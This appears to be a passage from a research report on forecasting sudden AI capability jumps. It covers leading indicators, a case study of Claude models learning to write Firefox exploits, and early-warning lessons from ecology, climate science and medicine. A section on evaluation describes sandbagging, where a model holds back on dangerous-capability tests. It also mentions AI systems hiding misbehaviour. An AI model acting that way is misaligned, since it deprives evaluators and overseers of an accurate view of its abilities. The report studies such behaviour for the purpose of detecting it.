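Some runs succeed at model sizes well below the size at which most do, so a planner can get a warning by training several small models. If one small run in five succeeds, a developer that trains a single small model has an 80% chance of seeing no success, while one that trains five has a 67% chance of seeing at least one. Repeating small runs is affordable, but nobody has shown that it would reveal the abilities that appear only in frontier models.

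Luck may also matter less in ordinary training than in these experiments. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of language-model runs in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. For Calder, a low score could still reflect an unlucky run, and the next model could do much better with nearly the same recipe.

### A new training method

Reasoning models are the clearest recent case of a new method causing a jump. After ordinary training, developers train them further to work through a problem at length before answering, largely by rewarding correct solutions. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

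The extra training probably took less than 10% of the computation used for GPT-4o's pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. Some of the gain came from letting the model think longer about each question. Epoch AI estimates that using the same computation for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a Chinese model, rose from 10% to 71% on a mathematics contest over 8,000 steps of the new training. Those steps used about a fifth as much computation as the model's pretraining.

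Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what a model can already do:

overall ability = base ability × (1 + contribution of reasoning)

If new methods multiply a model's ability, those that arrive later cause larger jumps because they act on a stronger base. For example, a method that triples ability adds 20 points to a base of 10 but 60 points to a base of 30. The multiplication is an assumption, but Ge and colleagues consider it realistic because reasoning depends on a strong base model.

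Developers can get more warning of a jump than outsiders because they can run pilot experiments and test the model repeatedly during the new training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that regulators can track large pretraining runs by the chips and energy they require, but that this approach fails when progress comes from other methods. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but a modest amount of reasoning training can make a model much stronger without exceeding that threshold.

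More gains may follow the first. Reasoning training started so small that developers could expand it quickly. Epoch AI estimates the growth in its computation at roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

### An unusually large increase in training compute

A much bigger training run than usual can also cause a jump. The best-documented example involves Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the major architectural changes they had proposed. Its 62-billion-parameter version took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and scaling it up roughly tenfold produced what Wei and colleagues call a significant jump.

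Epoch AI puts the growth of pretraining compute at four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in one step would equal about a year and a half of ordinary progress. Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity doesn't rule out such a jump, because Shah and colleagues apply it only where computation and other inputs grow fairly gradually.

Developers decide how much computation to use before training starts, and a run of this size takes months to prepare, so there is usually time to act. It is harder to know what to prepare for. Developers can predict the loss from the size of a run, but the Word in Context case shows that they can misjudge which abilities more computation will bring, even in their own models. Barez and colleagues describe a method that predicts emergence by giving small models extra training on the task, but it has only worked for predictions up to four times more computation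 ahead.

### Better use of a finished model

A model can become more capable after training ends if users give it better tools, write better prompts, or let it use more computation on each task. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much stronger programmer by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

More computation can also make up for poor reliability. In the example of the 50-step cyberattack, a model that is 90% reliable per step succeeds about once in 200 attempts. A user who can make 200 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 64% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed attack doesn't alert the victim.

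A technique's benefit can appear suddenly as models grow. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. A planner who had tried this only on small models would have concluded that it didn't help.

The training record gives almost no warning of these gains, because the model itself hasn't changed. They can also reach every copy already in use. The apparent jump in Calder's tests was an artefact of giving each model more computation, but when users everywhere gain the same advantage, what people can do with the model really does jump. Planners can reduce the surprise by testing with generous tools and computation before release, and by retesting older models whenever a better technique appears.

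### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems can help build their successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI improves the software behind AI, and the more capable systems that result find further improvements. Many copies could work in parallel around the clock if there were enough chips to run them.

The difficulty of fitting AI into a company's existing work could slow the loop, and scarce computing power could too, since testing a research idea takes computation however quickly someone thinks of it. Chan and colleagues think at least some acceleration is plausible, and METR has since measured it at Anthropic.

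Faster research makes progress steeper, but this can look like a jump to anyone who tests at fixed intervals. Suppose research at Calder ran four times as fast and its test scores also rose four times as fast. With a new model every three months, each one would gain 8 points instead of 2, and the second would pass the danger threshold of 70. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that deciding to develop the next model could bring a much larger jump than it does today.

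Safety research may also lag because, as Chan and colleagues note, safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Early signs of acceleration are more likely to appear in how a developer does its research than in its latest model's scores. Chan and colleagues propose tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its computing power.

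### Matching spending to the warning

Nobody has measured typical warning times for these mechanisms, so the middle column below is a judgement based on the evidence for each.

| Mechanism | Typical warning | Spending that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Chained steps | Long if the planner scores individual steps, little otherwise | Step-by-step scoring, and safeguards begun before whole tasks succeed |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Often long, but without a date | Continuous scores, larger test sets and retests of older models |
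| Skills learned one at a time | Some if the planner knows the prerequisites, almost none from overall loss | Tests of component skills and filtering of training data |
| Delayed generalisation | Possible internal signs, mostly found in hindsight | Tests during and after training, and research on models' internal workings |
| Chance differences between runs | Occasional successes in small models | Repeated small runs and a wider safety margin |
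| New training method | Weeks or months for the developer, little for outsiders | Tests during pilot runs, a reserve, and outside access to results before release |
| Unusually large training run | Months of notice about the run, less about which abilities it will bring | Safeguards before the run starts and tests at planned points within it |
| Better use of a finished model | Little or none, and possibly after release | Generous testing conditions, regular retests, monitoring and a reserve |
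| AI speeding up AI research | Gradual signs in how research is done, then less time to respond | Records of research automation, earlier safeguards and faster safety work |

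## Choosing tests that give advance warning

A planner can act on a warning only if someone runs a test that reveals it in time. Such a test is a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the ability of concern appears. Ecologists look for general signs of an approaching tipping point, such as slower recovery from disturbances, but an AI planner mostly needs indicators for one specific ability. One example is writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to take control of it. An indicator for this ability has to change early enough for the planner to respond, and it must not change when the ability is not coming.

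### Rare successes over many attempts

A model that will soon succeed regularly at a task may already succeed once in a few hundred attempts. Testers therefore give it the same task many times and count the successes.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

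*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. An ability with a 1% success rate therefore takes about 300 attempts to find. Conversely, a tester who sees 300 failures in a row can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

The costs below assume $10 per attempt, roughly what Anthropic paid when it ran one test several hundred times for about $4,000.

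| True success rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | Cost at $10 each | Chance that 300 attempts show a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | $300 | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 300 | $3,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $30,000 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $300,000 | 3% |

When the success rate is below 1%, simple counting soon becomes expensive. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller number of attempts to predict how many problems a model would solve in thousands. The usual method extends the curve from the first few attempts, but the curve may not settle into its final shape until later, so the prediction can be badly wrong. The paper's method instead estimates how difficulty varies across the problems and calculates the prediction from that. It also makes more attempts at the hardest problems, since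 a model with thousands of attempts will solve the others anyway. Its predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. The method assumes that every attempt starts fresh, so it does not cover a model that learns from its failures.

Another shortcut is to make the rare event common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an altered version of a model that gives harmful answers more readily, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 samples are harmful, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimated rate is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The team could estimate rates of that size with about 500 samples,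 and overall needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than its testers can try. The method measures the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then uses the ten highest probabilities to estimate how the maximum will grow as the number of queries increases. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But a forecast based on ten queries depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the test set. Across the paper's wider tests of worst-query risk, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

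Angell's and Jones's teams measured how often a model behaves badly, which depends on both its ability and its training to refuse. A planner can use their methods to estimate how often a safeguard will fail, but they are less suited to predicting skills the model has yet to learn.

### The Firefox exploits

In late 2025 Anthropic noticed that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. Anthropic then built a harder test from past flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on that test and then found 22 new flaws in two weeks. Anthropic next asked the model to turn the flaws it had found into working exploits, in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's defences. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting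 them was unlikely to last very long.

It lasted about a month, until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, a stronger model that it offered only to selected partners. When Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the formal version of the test, which has 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each. If the 181 exploits came from those 250 attempts, the success rate was about 72%.

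If the "several hundred" earlier attempts were 400, two successes suggest a success rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06% to 1.8%. A planner could have inferred that Opus 4.6 had the ability but was very unreliable. At a 0.5% rate, an attacker would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which would cost $6,000 at $10 each. This estimate applies only to the weakened browser. A test of 100 attempts would probably have missed the ability.

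The planner could not have inferred when the success rate would rise, because a single low reading doesn't show how fast the rate is changing. In the earlier example of a 50-step attack, a 0.5% success rate corresponds to 90% reliability per step, and 72% corresponds to 99.4%. Two successes cannot show whether the next model will make half as many mistakes or a fifteenth as many.

The attempts were also less independent than the formula assumes. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, even when the run started from a different crash. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models after Anthropic removed those two bugs. But several hundred attempts on one browser test only a few problems. With a different browser, Opus 4.6 might have had no successes, or many more.

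ExploitGym is a broader test than the Firefox one, covering 898 flaws in many programs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of these flaws as intended, while Mythos Preview exploited 157. The rise from 1.7% to 17% is large but much less abrupt than the Firefox result.

Even with a perfect interpretation of the two Firefox successes, most planners would have had their warning too late. Anthropic had given its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, before the public had read about the earlier model's results. Calder needs nine months to build its safeguards, so it would need an indicator that changes much earlier.

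### Component tasks and partial credit

Testing the steps that lead up to an ability can give an earlier signal. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, divides exploit writing into 16 abilities in five tiers, from reaching a flaw to running any code the attacker wants. A program checks each ability. The tasks use 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

All the models that Cheng and colleagues describe could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress on the intermediate steps, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of V8's sandbox, the barrier that contains an attack. Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model fully exploited any with the same tools. If the test had counted only full exploits, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, like much weaker models, but the component scores would have shown that it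 was getting closer. However, ExploitBench appeared only after Mythos Preview, so nobody has shown that a planner could have used it to predict the jump.

Component tasks can also help rule out an ability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, uses tasks that seem to be prerequisites for a dangerous ability. If a model fails one despite a serious effort to make it succeed, it very likely lacks the dangerous ability too. A pass is harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, but this didn't show when a model would be able to exploit them.

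Progress on one component can lower the overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better on the Firefox test after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs. Anthropic suspects that the model could recognise these bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored other bugs more thoroughly once these were gone.

Where a task has no obvious steps, a planner can give partial credit for how closely a model follows an expert. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a model an expert's written solution and record how highly it ranks each next token that the expert used. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to solve anything. The team derived 80 scores from these records, used some benchmarks to train a formula that combines the scores, and tested the formula on other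 benchmarks.

Across 18 models and six difficult benchmarks, the formula's ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.81 with their real ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In a separate experiment on models in training, expert-based scores predicted later accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computation with about half the error of existing methods.

However, no single score was good enough. The best one the team could pick in advance averaged 0.54, so a planner needs results from related tasks on which some models already succeed. A ranking also shows which model is closest to an ability, but not when any of them will reach it. Someone also has to supply the expert solutions, which for weapons would themselves be dangerous.

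### Fine-tuning a current model

Fine-tuning gives an existing model extra training on one kind of task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a lower level of general ability than models that only see a few examples in their prompt. More fine-tuning data lowers that level further. The team measured general ability by loss and fitted the curve

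loss at which success begins = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, α and *C* are constants estimated from the results. To predict when future models will succeed without fine-tuning, they set *D* to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

They tried this on four benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed. In some cases, they could predict the point at which models begin to succeed, using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for pretraining compute, that gives almost a year's warning. This would be enough for Calder, provided the ability comes from more pretraining rather than a new method.

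Larger models could do all four benchmarks, so the results do not show how often the method would predict an ability that never arrives. The method also requires the planner to train a model in the ability the planner is worried about. For exploits or biology, this requires secure systems and strict control over who can use the fine-tuned copy.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

Developers usually train small models before a large one, so extrapolating from them adds little cost. The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to the size of a training run or to the loss it reaches. These formulas predict loss well, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on individual tasks and found a close fit to a linear law only 39% of the time. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could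 completely change the trend.

More flexible methods make more accurate predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later results on a task from its earlier ones, without assuming any particular curve. Its average error was 1.99% over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The error could still be large on the one task that matters, and a model's past scores give the network little information if they are all zero.

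Another option is to forecast the loss and then look up what other models with that loss can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal perplexity, a measure derived from loss, tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. But Patel and colleagues cite research in which models with nearly identical loss differed sharply in ability. The relationship is probably more reliable among models with similar training than among those given different kinds of further training. The method also requires another model to have already reached the same loss, so it helps developers following the frontier more than those leading it.

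A planner outside the companies can extrapolate from published models instead. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to only the best results at each date or level of computation. It applies this method to benchmarks including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench challenge Anthropic ran, on every attempt, so even an accurate forecast for Cybench would no longer help a planner.

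The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable capability jumps are, and that it is unclear whether new methods will make the jumps easier to forecast.

### Measurements inside the model

A developer can also watch for the internal parts that an ability depends on. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random seeds. All of them learned to continue a repeated pattern by forming induction heads, which rely on a simpler part that looks back at the previous token. Howe treated the appearance of that part as the warning.

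The 30 models formed the simpler part in almost the same order as they acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the time it took the ability to appear. A rule based on loss ranked the models just as well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so a high correlation alone does not make a measure a useful leading indicator. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new training runs. Its predicted intervals were right for 10 out of 10 models with a different design and 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

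Howe also tried to make the method fail by using a language where the simpler part was useful for other reasons. The part appeared in all ten models that could never acquire the ability, so the method gave a false alarm for each one. Also requiring an early change in behaviour at the same time removed the false alarms. Changing the training settings could more than double the length of the warning, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion of the time elapsed.

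Because Howe made these forecasts in advance, they are stronger evidence than the mostly retrospective studies that Barez and colleagues describe. But they cover only one simple ability in two-layer models, and Howe points out that most abilities of concern have no known internal precursor. The warning is also short. If the ability appeared at the end of a three-month training run, 15% of that time would be about two weeks, enough to pause the run but not to build new safeguards.

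### What blinds an indicator

A test shows little further progress once models score near its maximum. After the release of Mythos Preview, some people argued that it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributed this view partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, and partly to tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. With newer and harder tests included, Epoch AI estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

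A test can saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow a full exploit. If the share is 65%, the midpoint of that range, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks but about 27% of the achievable ones. A planner should estimate the highest possible score before deciding how much room a test has left.

Hard tests can also be missing. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. In June 2026 Epoch AI still knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Planners could therefore measure a model's ability to exploit flaws much better than its ability to find them.

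The elicitation gap can make an indicator move too late. When outside testers tried Mythos Preview on simulated networks, its performance was still improving when it reached their token limit, and Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound. Only one other model achieved any full exploits on ExploitBench, and it managed its two only with proprietary software built around it. Planners can check for this problem by repeating a test with larger and larger budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the model's true ability is higher than the test shows.

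Under METR's template, testers should not conclude that a model cannot do something until they have tried as hard as a malicious person with full access to the model might. That effort could include fine-tuning the model, giving it the best available tools and having several copies work together.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Running more attempts does not help, because a model that recognises the test and holds back can fail every attempt for the same reason. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview looked for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests, and for internal signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. Fine-tuning the model on the task can help expose hidden ability. Testers should also suspect sandbagging when a model fails easy components but passes harder tasks that depend on them.

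### Building harder tests or running existing ones

Once the best models score close to the maximum on a test, running it again gives almost no warning. Evaluators may still be tempted to reuse old tests because running one is often cheap (the Firefox attempts cost about $4,000), while a good new benchmark takes specialists months to design and check.

Nobody has measured the best way to divide a testing budget between building harder tests and running them. For an ability improving as quickly as exploit writing, a reasonable starting point is to spend two-thirds on building and one-third on running. If the best models still score below half on a sound test, the planner can reverse those shares. Once a model gets more than about 80% of the achievable marks, a small sample of the old test is enough to check that nothing has broken.

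Planners should start building new tests before the current ones saturate, because a test can go from nearly impossible to fairly easy in a single release. On the Firefox test, the success rate rose from about 0.5% to 72% between two models. Planners should always have at least one test that no current model can complete, with component scores that show how close each model is. If every model also scores zero on the components, the test needs easier steps.

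The planner should spend the testing budget first on tasks that models almost always fail, with about 300 attempts at each kind of task. Those attempts should be spread over different programs or problems, because the Firefox results depended heavily on two bugs. METR's template saves money by starting with cheap benchmarks and requiring more intensive evaluations only once a model passes a conservative score on them.

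Public institutes and funders are well placed to pay for building tests, since many developers can use the same test. University researchers led the work on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic ran its own models on both tests. Test builders should keep some tasks private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

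## How well early warning has worked in ecology, climate science and medicine

Counting rare successes and scoring component skills help only if a planner already knows which ability to worry about. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a statistical sign that appears before many kinds of sudden change, even when nobody understands the cause. If AI progress showed such a sign, a planner could watch one or two numbers instead of building a new test for every danger.

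### Critical slowing down

The theory behind early warning concerns tipping points, where a small change in conditions moves a system into a different state that is hard to leave. A lake that receives slightly more fertiliser each year may stay clear for a long time and then fill with algae. While the lake is far from its tipping point, it recovers quickly from a storm or a hot week. Closer to the tipping point, the processes that restore it weaken and each recovery takes longer, which researchers call critical slowing down.

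The simplest model follows one quantity *x*, such as the amount of algae:

change in *x* per week = *r* × (usual level − *x*) + random shocks

Here *r* is the recovery rate. If no further shocks arrive, a fraction e^(−*rt*) of a disturbance is left after *t* weeks, so the correlation between measurements one week apart is e^(−*r*). The variance, which measures the size of the swings, settles where shocks add as much as recovery removes. If shocks add *s*² a week and recovery removes 2*r* times the current variance, the balance is at *s*²/(2*r*). *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives general versions of both formulas. With *s*² set to 2, they produce these values:

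| Recovery rate *r* per week | Time to recover halfway | Correlation between weekly measurements | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 weeks | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 weeks | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 weeks | 0.90 | 10 |

As recovery slows, successive measurements become more alike and their swings get larger. Anyone with a long enough record can check for both changes without knowing any lake biology.

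Most of the slowing happens late, however. The standard equation for a tipping point of this kind is

change in *x* = *a* − *x*²

where *a* is the remaining distance to the tipping point. The system rests at √*a*, and small disturbances die away at a rate of 2√*a*. If *a* shrinks steadily, the recovery rate has only halved by the time three-quarters of the distance is gone. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that in complex systems the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the tipping point.

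### Experiments on whole lakes

The best evidence comes from researchers who deliberately pushed real lakes towards a change. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes a lake full of small fish where the team gradually added a predator, largemouth bass. The lake held 39 adult bass at the start, and the team added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009. The bass then produced about 1,300 young. By late summer 2010, small fish were as scarce as in a neighbouring lake where bass already dominated, which the team left alone as a reference. The team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, in both lakes every five minutes.

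During 2009 and early 2010, chlorophyll in the first lake swung more widely, its recovery rate at times fell close to zero, and its autocorrelation (the correlation between successive measurements) came close to one. The reference lake had the same weather, so weather could not explain the difference. These signs appeared after the food web had begun to change, but more than a year before it finished changing. The experiment did not test whether anyone could have reversed the change.

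In a later experiment, which used nutrients instead of fish, researchers acted on the warning. *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (Samarrai, 2017) describes how a team led by Michael Pace set limits that would trigger a response, then slowly enriched a lake in Michigan. When the lake exceeded the limits, the team stopped adding nutrients and the algae soon declined. Another lake, which the team kept enriching, developed a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, which was long enough because the team could stop adding nutrients immediately. Pace still thought it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

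*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* pools several lake experiments and finds that alarms based on the standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. Alarms based on autocorrelation were no more frequent before a bloom than at other times, for any variable. Yet in the experiment behind *Time scale of resilience loss*, researchers took rising autocorrelation as a warning and stopped fertilising.

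The record is much worse outside experiments. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records of 9 to 30 years from nine lakes around the world. Counting plant and animal plankton separately gave 18 communities. Many had changed abruptly, but only four fitted the pattern of a true tipping point. Most indicators predicted no better than chance, even though the team had chosen the data processing that suited each method best. The best approach combined several species and classified yearly records correctly with a probability of 71%, but the 95% interval was 47% to 87%.

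### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and keeps western Europe mild. Some climate models suggest it could collapse. Researchers can't run a controlled experiment on an ocean, so they have to look for slowing down in historical records, most of which measure the circulation only indirectly.

The climate scientist Niklas Boers found warning signals in eight such records. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) replied that variance had risen in all eight because ocean measurements had become more frequent. Many areas had no real observations in the early decades, and the dataset filled the gaps with default values. Sampling climate models in the same patchy way produced apparent warning signals in models that had none.

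Attempts to date a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation have been even less successful. An earlier study had placed it between 2025 and 2095. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tried other datasets and methods and got dates from 2050 to 8065. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, points out that the circulation might shut down region by region. In a simple model of that process, it was hard to tell from the warning signals whether a partial or a full collapse was coming, or when.

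Other researchers think the warning is real. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds declining stability in the same part of the North Atlantic in both observations and climate models, and concludes that the models probably overstate the circulation's stability. Caesar (2026), in *The AMOC is weakening*, argues from several lines of evidence that the circulation is already slowing, which is a weaker claim than that it is approaching collapse.

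*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts from several disciplines. It describes broad agreement that the circulation will weaken, but also that statistical early warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. The participants were particularly worried about false alarms. They also agreed that about 20 years of direct measurements is too short a record to separate human influence from natural variation, but disagreed about whether the circulation had already weakened since 1850.

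### Epileptic seizures and earthquakes

Warnings are easier to test in medicine than in climate science because a patient with epilepsy may have many seizures, and researchers can check a warning against each one. Maturana, Meisel and colleagues (2020), in *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*, analysed long recordings from electrodes implanted in 14 patients. Their measures of slowing down rose and fell over hours and days. Combined with abnormal bursts of brain activity between seizures, these cycles tracked seizure risk.

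Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*. They examined 105 seizures in 28 people and compared the variance and autocorrelation with artificial data that had no link to the seizures. Neither statistic gave a warning. Both studies could be right if slowing down occurs on days when a seizure is more likely but does not reliably appear just before each one. A patient could still use such a forecast to decide when to avoid swimming alone, but not to know when to lie down before a seizure.

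Earthquake scientists have long-term forecasts of that kind but no reliable short-term prediction. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck near Parkfield, California, roughly every 22 years since 1857. In 1985 scientists at the US Geological Survey estimated a 95% chance that the next would come by early 1993, and the agency and its partners placed a dense network of instruments around the fault. The earthquake came in September 2004. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) reports that the instruments recorded no clear short-term precursor, so dense measurement was not enough by itself.

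Places with a high earthquake risk therefore rely on building codes, which protect people whenever the shaking starts. Alarm systems detect an earthquake only after it has begun and give more distant places a few seconds' notice, which is enough to slow a train if its brakes are automatic.

### False alarms and the prosecutor's fallacy

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) set out to measure how often warning signals were wrong, which few earlier studies had done. They used 40 measurements of a simulated population, 16 of a laboratory population of water fleas, and 121 from an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation. For each dataset, they fitted one model of a stable system and another of a system drifting towards a tipping point, then simulated 500 histories from each model.

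They tested two kinds of alarm. One went off when variance showed a strong enough upward trend, and the other when the drifting model explained the data sufficiently better than the stable model. A more sensitive alarm catches more of the drifting histories but also goes off for more of the stable ones, so each alarm has to be judged on both its detection rate and its false alarm rate.

| Record | Variance: false alarms at 90% detection | Model comparison: false alarms at 90% detection | Variance: detection at 5% false alarms | Model comparison: detection at 5% false alarms |
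|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population (40 points) | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas (16 points) | 81% | 35% | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core (121 points) | 93% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

An alarm that went off at random 90% of the time would also have a 90% detection rate and a 90% false alarm rate. Variance was therefore useless on the ice core and little better on the water fleas. Model comparison was perfect on the longest record but made many mistakes on the other two. The conditions were favourable, because every drifting history was approaching the kind of tipping point the statistics are meant to detect.

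False alarms matter even more when tipping points are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are approaching one. With the best variance result in the table, the alarm would go off for 90 of those 100 and for 441 of the 900 stable systems, so only 17% of alarms would be right.

Boettiger and Hastings also list sudden changes that the theory cannot predict. A large outside shock or an unlucky run of small ones can push a system past a threshold, or conditions can change too quickly to leave a trend. False alarms are also possible. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a system with no tipping point because the shocks have changed.

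Another problem is testing a warning signal only on systems known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this with a California trial in which the prosecution argued that fewer than one person in 12 million would match a description. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968. Even if a random innocent person is very unlikely to match, someone who does match may well be innocent, because a big city may contain several people who match.

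To show how the fallacy affects warning signals, they simulated a population under constant conditions, so that it could collapse only by chance, and selected the 266 runs in which it collapsed. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in these runs than in the simulations as a whole, although conditions were not drifting towards a tipping point. A chance series of deaths moves the population quickly in one direction, which makes successive measurements more alike and the swings larger. A researcher who looked only at the collapses would have counted these signals as successful predictions.

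The model-based method found no drift in any of the 266 runs, though Boettiger and Hastings do not claim it is immune to the fallacy. Experiments like the one with the bass avoid the fallacy because the researchers choose their lake before they know what will happen to it.

### Newer methods

One response to these criticisms is to train a neural network to recognise an approaching transition. O'Brien and colleagues tested one, EWSNet, on their lake records. One version correctly identified 92% of the monthly records that were heading for a transition but only 20% of those that weren't. A version trained on rescaled data identified 12% and 77%, so this technical choice turned a detector that nearly always raised the alarm into one that seldom did.

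O'Brien and colleagues think that training on data from similar systems might help, and that the oversensitive version has some merit where missing a transition is worse than responding unnecessarily. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that machine-learned detectors can succeed on artificial data, but researchers have rarely tried them on real data.

Climate scientists have also begun to look for signals specific to one mechanism. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2023) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) in a detailed climate model and found that the classical early warning statistics depended on the period analysed. It proposed watching instead for a minimum in the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. *Probability Estimates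 of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (Smolders, 2024) also found that salinity data from near that boundary gave the best estimates of the collapse date in the model.

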